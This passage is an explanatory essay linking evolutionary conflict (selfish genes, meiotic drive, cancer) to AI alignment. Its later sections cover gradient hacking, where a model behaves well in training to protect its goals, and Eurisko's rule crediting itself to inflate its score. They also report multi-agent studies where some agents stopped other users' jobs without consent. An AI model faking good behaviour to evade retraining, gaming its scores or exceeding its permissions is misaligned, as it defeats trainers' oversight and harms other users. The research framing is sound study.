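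Hamilton's original definition of inclusive fitness leaves out offspring that an individual has only because others helped. Suppose a bird raises six chicks, but only because her full sister helps. Under Hamilton's definition, the mother scores 0 and the helper scores 6 × ½ = 3, which makes helping look better than breeding. Fromhage and Jennions credit the mother with all six chicks, since there would be none without her. A later paper, *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution* (2024), describes a similar concept of fitness as combining Richard Dawkins's view of genes as the units of selection with Leigh's parliament of genes.

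Genes that work against the majority interest can still spread for a time. A gene on the Y chromosome might make fathers kill their daughters to feed their sons, but Fromhage and Jennions expect selection on the rest of the genome to eliminate such behaviour. Their theory predicts where evolution tends to go in the long run, but getting there may take a very long time. The mouse *t* haplotype, for example, has lasted for at least a million years.

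Ecology also affects how well selection on organisms restrains selfish elements. In *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements*, Schenkel, Patten and Ågren show that mating systems, reproductive compensation and population structure can weaken or remove the disadvantages that usually hold back elements that kill their rivals. For instance, a sperm-killing gene is at less of a disadvantage where females mate only once, because its carriers' sperm don't compete with other males' sperm.

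Philosophers have asked whether an organism needs complete unity to count as an agent. *How many ways can you die* reports Okasha's view that unity of purpose sometimes breaks down, because some traits evolve by chance or for the benefit of a gene. An organism can still be an agent with respect to its other traits. In *The Paradox of the Organism*, a 2025 collection edited by Ågren and Patten, Philippe Huneman writes about organisms both as agents and as ecosystems. Both descriptions can apply to one body at once. A person looking for food behaves as an agent, while mutant clones in the lining of the mouth compete for space like plants in a meadow.

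In another chapter, Pierrick Bourrat examines in what sense levels of selection can conflict at all. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Paradox of the Organism*, one contributor, an evolutionary biologist, thinks we should understand such "conflict" metaphorically. This doubt is reasonable when the supposed conflict is between a group and its own members. Bourrat and colleagues, for example, object to separating the fitness of the *Pseudomonas* mats from that of their cells.

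Gardner and Úbeda's definition avoids this difficulty by comparing genes in the same body instead of comparing levels. The maternal and paternal copies of *Igf2* each have an even chance of entering any egg or sperm, so neither has an advantage over the other within the organism. They still conflict, because the mother's other offspring are more likely to carry the maternal copy than the paternal one.

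## What has been inferred for AI systems built of subagents

Some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, suspect that an AI system can also consist of parts with conflicting goals. The parts might be inside one model or be complete AI agents working as a team. Researchers have run experiments on teams, but the arguments about single models are mostly untested.

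### Goals that bargain with one another

*Coalitional agency* (2024), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, treats an AI's goals as subagents that protect their own interests and understand their situation. Ngo had argued that a more intelligent AI would tend to simplify its goals, perhaps until it pursued a single goal of no value to people. If existing goals can bargain against this simplification, some may survive. A goal that gained influence early could keep that influence as the rest of the AI became more capable, much as childhood goals still affect an adult.

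A bargain helps only if the AI keeps it, and a later, smarter version of the AI may regard an earlier promise as a mistake. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the commitments it makes now. This resembles reciprocity, except that a past self cannot retaliate, and differs from fair meiosis, which works without promises.

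Ngo's examples are people, companies and the United States, not genes or cells. He admits that simple subagents are unlikely to understand their situation, and that training may change an AI's goals without the subagents' consent. He responds to the second point that an AI may learn to influence its training, for example by choosing the data. One reader objected that the essay does not explain what a goal is.

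Ngo has since looked for a theory of agency that applies at every scale, from parts of a mind to countries. The standard theory combines two agents by taking a weighted average of what they value. Suppose Alice and Bob divide ten cakes, and each values cakes in proportion to how many they get. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, the combined agent gives her all ten. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all divisions, so a tiny incentive could change which one it picks. Ngo prefers procedures that protect each member's interests, such as letting one cut and the other choose. Critics reply that if Alice values cakes this way, she should prefer a 50% chance of eleven cakes to a guaranteed five. Ngo worries that whoever loses such a gamble has a reason to back out.

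The objection most relevant to biology is that selection favours cooperation more strongly within an individual than within a community, because an animal's parts survive or die together and a community's members do not. Developers also usually train an AI model as a whole. This shared-fate explanation fits the finding that biologists can treat a group as one maximizing agent only under special conditions, such as clonality.

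### Coalitions as new units of selection

A related argument in alignment research draws on evolution. Suppose organisms play the Prisoner's Dilemma in many separate patches. Defectors do best within a patch, but patches of cooperators do best overall. If the members of a patch keep outsiders out, police one another, reproduce together and lose the ability to defect, the patch becomes a new unit of selection and its members become subagents of a larger agent.

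The argument also implies that some conflict will remain inside this agent. Selection cannot reliably act on fitness differences much smaller than one divided by the population size, because chance outweighs them. In a population of 10,000 hosts, that limit is 0.01%. If a subagent gains a 1% fitness advantage while reducing its host's fitness by 0.001%, selection between hosts is too weak to stop it. By analogy, an AI could remain slightly inconsistent even after extensive training, and circuits that detect anomalies might play the role of policing.

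The biological part of this argument is plausible, but it barely explains how policing spreads while it is still rare, which is the hardest step. Its application to AI is still a metaphor, because nobody has shown that circuits in a trained model compete as the members of a patch do.

### Selfish genes and gradient hacking

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, *gradient descent* repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's error. *Gradient hacking* is the possibility that a model, or part of one, could influence these changes to protect itself.

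Alignment writers compare two versions of gradient hacking with biological cheating:

- A model with its own goals might behave well during training so that the algorithm leaves those goals alone. They compare this to cancer cells that evade the body's controls.
- A circuit, meaning a group of weights that work together, might persist because disturbing it would increase the model's error. They compare this to meiotic drive.

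In sexual organisms, *recombination*, the exchange of DNA between paired chromosomes, can separate the genes that a cheat such as the mouse *t* haplotype needs to keep together. Some writers see no direct equivalent of recombination in gradient descent. Others suggest that *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, could play a similar role because it would stop a circuit from relying on its partners. But dropout might also favour circuits with built-in redundancy, which would be harder to remove.

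The closest real case is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat described in 1983, which was not a neural network. It gave each of its rules a score called Worth and could invent new rules. One new rule soon reached nearly the maximum score. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He responded by putting some of the code where the rules could not change it. Eurisko's rules could cheat because each had its own score, and Lenat acted as an outside enforcer, which a genome lacks.

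### Cancer as a failure of communication

Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026), in *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, explain cancer differently. Cells exchange electrical signals through channels called gap junctions, and Lyons and colleagues think these signals hold information about the body's overall form. A cell that loses contact with this network goes back to pursuing the goals of a single cell. They write that cancer cells "just have smaller selves" and are not more selfish.

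They apply the same idea to economics, where an *externality* is an effect on people that they did not choose, such as noise from a neighbour's party. They redefine it as an event that matters to an agent's goals but that the agent cannot regulate. Prices connect people as electrical signals connect cells, because a shortage felt by one buyer raises the price for everyone. They conclude that alignment is a property of a whole system, and that the task is more to connect AIs to such signals than to give them the right values.

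One proposed tool, an "alignment compiler", is modelled on a market that economists have suggested for central banks. People would trade contracts on the growth of total spending, and the bank would adjust its policy until the contracts' price matched its target. Similar markets might show what would lead AIs to cooperate with people.

Lyons and colleagues cite experiments in which changing bioelectric signals prevented or reversed tumours. But lost signals alone do not explain why mutations in particular genes, such as *TP53*, spread through tissues so often. Signals also work in a body partly because its cells are near-clones and so share an interest in responding to them. An AI could receive accurate information about the harm it causes and continue anyway. Payment could give it a reason to stop, but only if it valued the payment and could not gain more by breaking the deal.

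### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Paul Rainey argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that humans and AI could become a single unit of selection. He also worked on the *Pseudomonas* mats, where researchers imposed a life cycle on groups of bacteria, and he suggests that cultural practices could do the same for people and their devices. Children would need to inherit the interactions with AI that affected their parents' survival and reproduction, which could happen if people copied the algorithms on parents' devices to their children's.

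In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing interdependence could lead to such a transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares it to the fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cell, and reports that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI. The institute's later *When does a tool become part of an individual?* specifies that human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization for selection to act on the combination.

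Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts the question but adds that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one, so a human–AI pair might reproduce as a unit without thinking as one.

The biological model here is an egalitarian alliance whose partners share a route to the next generation. Software can also spread by other routes. A company can copy an AI to millions of strangers whether or not it helps its users raise children. In this respect, the AI is more like a root bacterium that returns to the soil than like a mitochondrion. A company can also replace the software on every device at once, which would erase whatever the children had inherited.

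### Comparing the terms one by one

None of these writers works through the biological terms one by one. The comparison below is an inference from the definitions, not an established result.

| Biological term | Parts of one trained model | Agents in a team |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Training strengthens or weakens a part, but the part makes no copies of itself | An operator starts more copies of a model or reuses a role |
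| Common exit | Nearly complete, because people usually copy, release or delete all the weights together | Exists only if the operator keeps or drops the team as a whole |
| Suppressor | A circuit that cancels another's effect | A monitor, or a member with the power to change others' work |
| Repeated meeting | The same parts work on input after input, but the weights usually stay fixed during use | Agents exchange messages during a task, but need records to carry anything over to the next |

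The parts of one model have a stronger shared fate than genes do. If *L* is the model's error, ordinary gradient descent changes each weight *w* by

Δ*w* = −*η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step and ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the error rises as *w* increases. Every weight changes according to its effect on the same error, so no weight has a separate score that it could raise at the others' expense. In terms of Price's equation, this is like having selection between groups and none within them.

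A part can still be hard to remove. Suppose a model's answer is *a* × *b*, the right answer is 1, and both weights are 1. If something lowers *a* to 0.5, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.25 and training pushes *a* back up, even though *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2 would work just as well. The weight *a* is protected only because *b* has adapted to it. This resembles ordinary dependence between genes that evolved together more than it resembles meiotic drive.

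Shared fate among a model's subagents would align them with one another, but not with the people who use the model. A model that behaved well only to avoid retraining could be completely unified. Comparing it to a cheating cell would then be misleading, because the conflict would be between the model and its trainers rather than among its subagents.

Copies of the same model in a team have identical weights, so they resemble genetically identical cells. Such cells have little reason to cheat one another, but they can still fail to coordinate.

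### Teams that share a goal

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether AI agents that act safely alone also do so in teams. The agents were language models that could use tools, for example to write and run code. Each team had one project manager and eight coders, all copies of the same model, but each agent saw only its own conversation and the team's shared files. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and setup.

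In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 of those 28, which costs at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals.

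Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models. But capability did not predict the gap in general. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

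Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers looked specifically for safety problems. A group chat helped some models. Making one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file, helped more, though how much varied by model. The most reliable setup had both a safety lead and a written safety specification from the manager.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice harm and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task across models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The link was weaker in the news task, where it was consistent for only one model.

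Identical copies with a common goal can therefore do worse than one agent, even though none of them gains by cheating. The safety lead resembles policing because one member corrects the others' work, but the researchers created the role, and it dealt more with neglect than with selfishness.

### Teams whose members serve different people

Conflicting interests are more likely when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. The table gives results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could exchange messages.

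| Setting and measure | Model | One agent per user | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget (share of the best possible value) | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Programmers share a queue for software changes (share of the best possible value) | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Patients share a clinic's calendar (urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked) | Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% |
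| | Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared order or booking, and the coordinator met a user's particular request about twice as often as teams did.

Some failures looked like passivity. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Other failures looked more like conflict. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the interference did not necessarily harm the group.

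The best remedy depended on the setting. Adding an agent as team lead improved every group that shared a computing budget, and a lead told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator. Among the personal assistants, letting only a lead complete the order did no better than rerunning the failed cases. When each agent had to read its messages before completing an order, agents honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, against 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged.

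*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) adds evidence that identical agents need some way to act differently. Groups of nine agents tried to complete eight jobs. In two of the models tested, Sol and Gemini, groups completed an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent's instructions contained a different number, compared with 5.12 and 5.50 when all nine had the same number. The different numbers barely changed the overall share of agents choosing each option, but they spread those choices more evenly across groups. Cells in a clonal body, such as the body cells and reproductive cells of *Volvox*, also need signals to take on different roles.

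### From teams to the parts of a model

These experiments do not show what happens inside a single model. Agents in a team have separate information and exchange messages that researchers can read. The parts of a model share one computation and have no separate instructions or users. A team can therefore fail because information or responsibility is divided in ways that may have no equivalent inside a model. The studies also did not test whether agents punish a partner for its conduct in an earlier task, so they provide little evidence about reciprocity.

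A closer equivalent of the biological experiments would be to find a circuit that seems to suppress another, disable the suppressing circuit and continue training. If the other circuit then grew while the model's error rose, that would be evidence of conflict and policing inside the model. If training instead repaired the damage, shared fate would be enough to explain the result.
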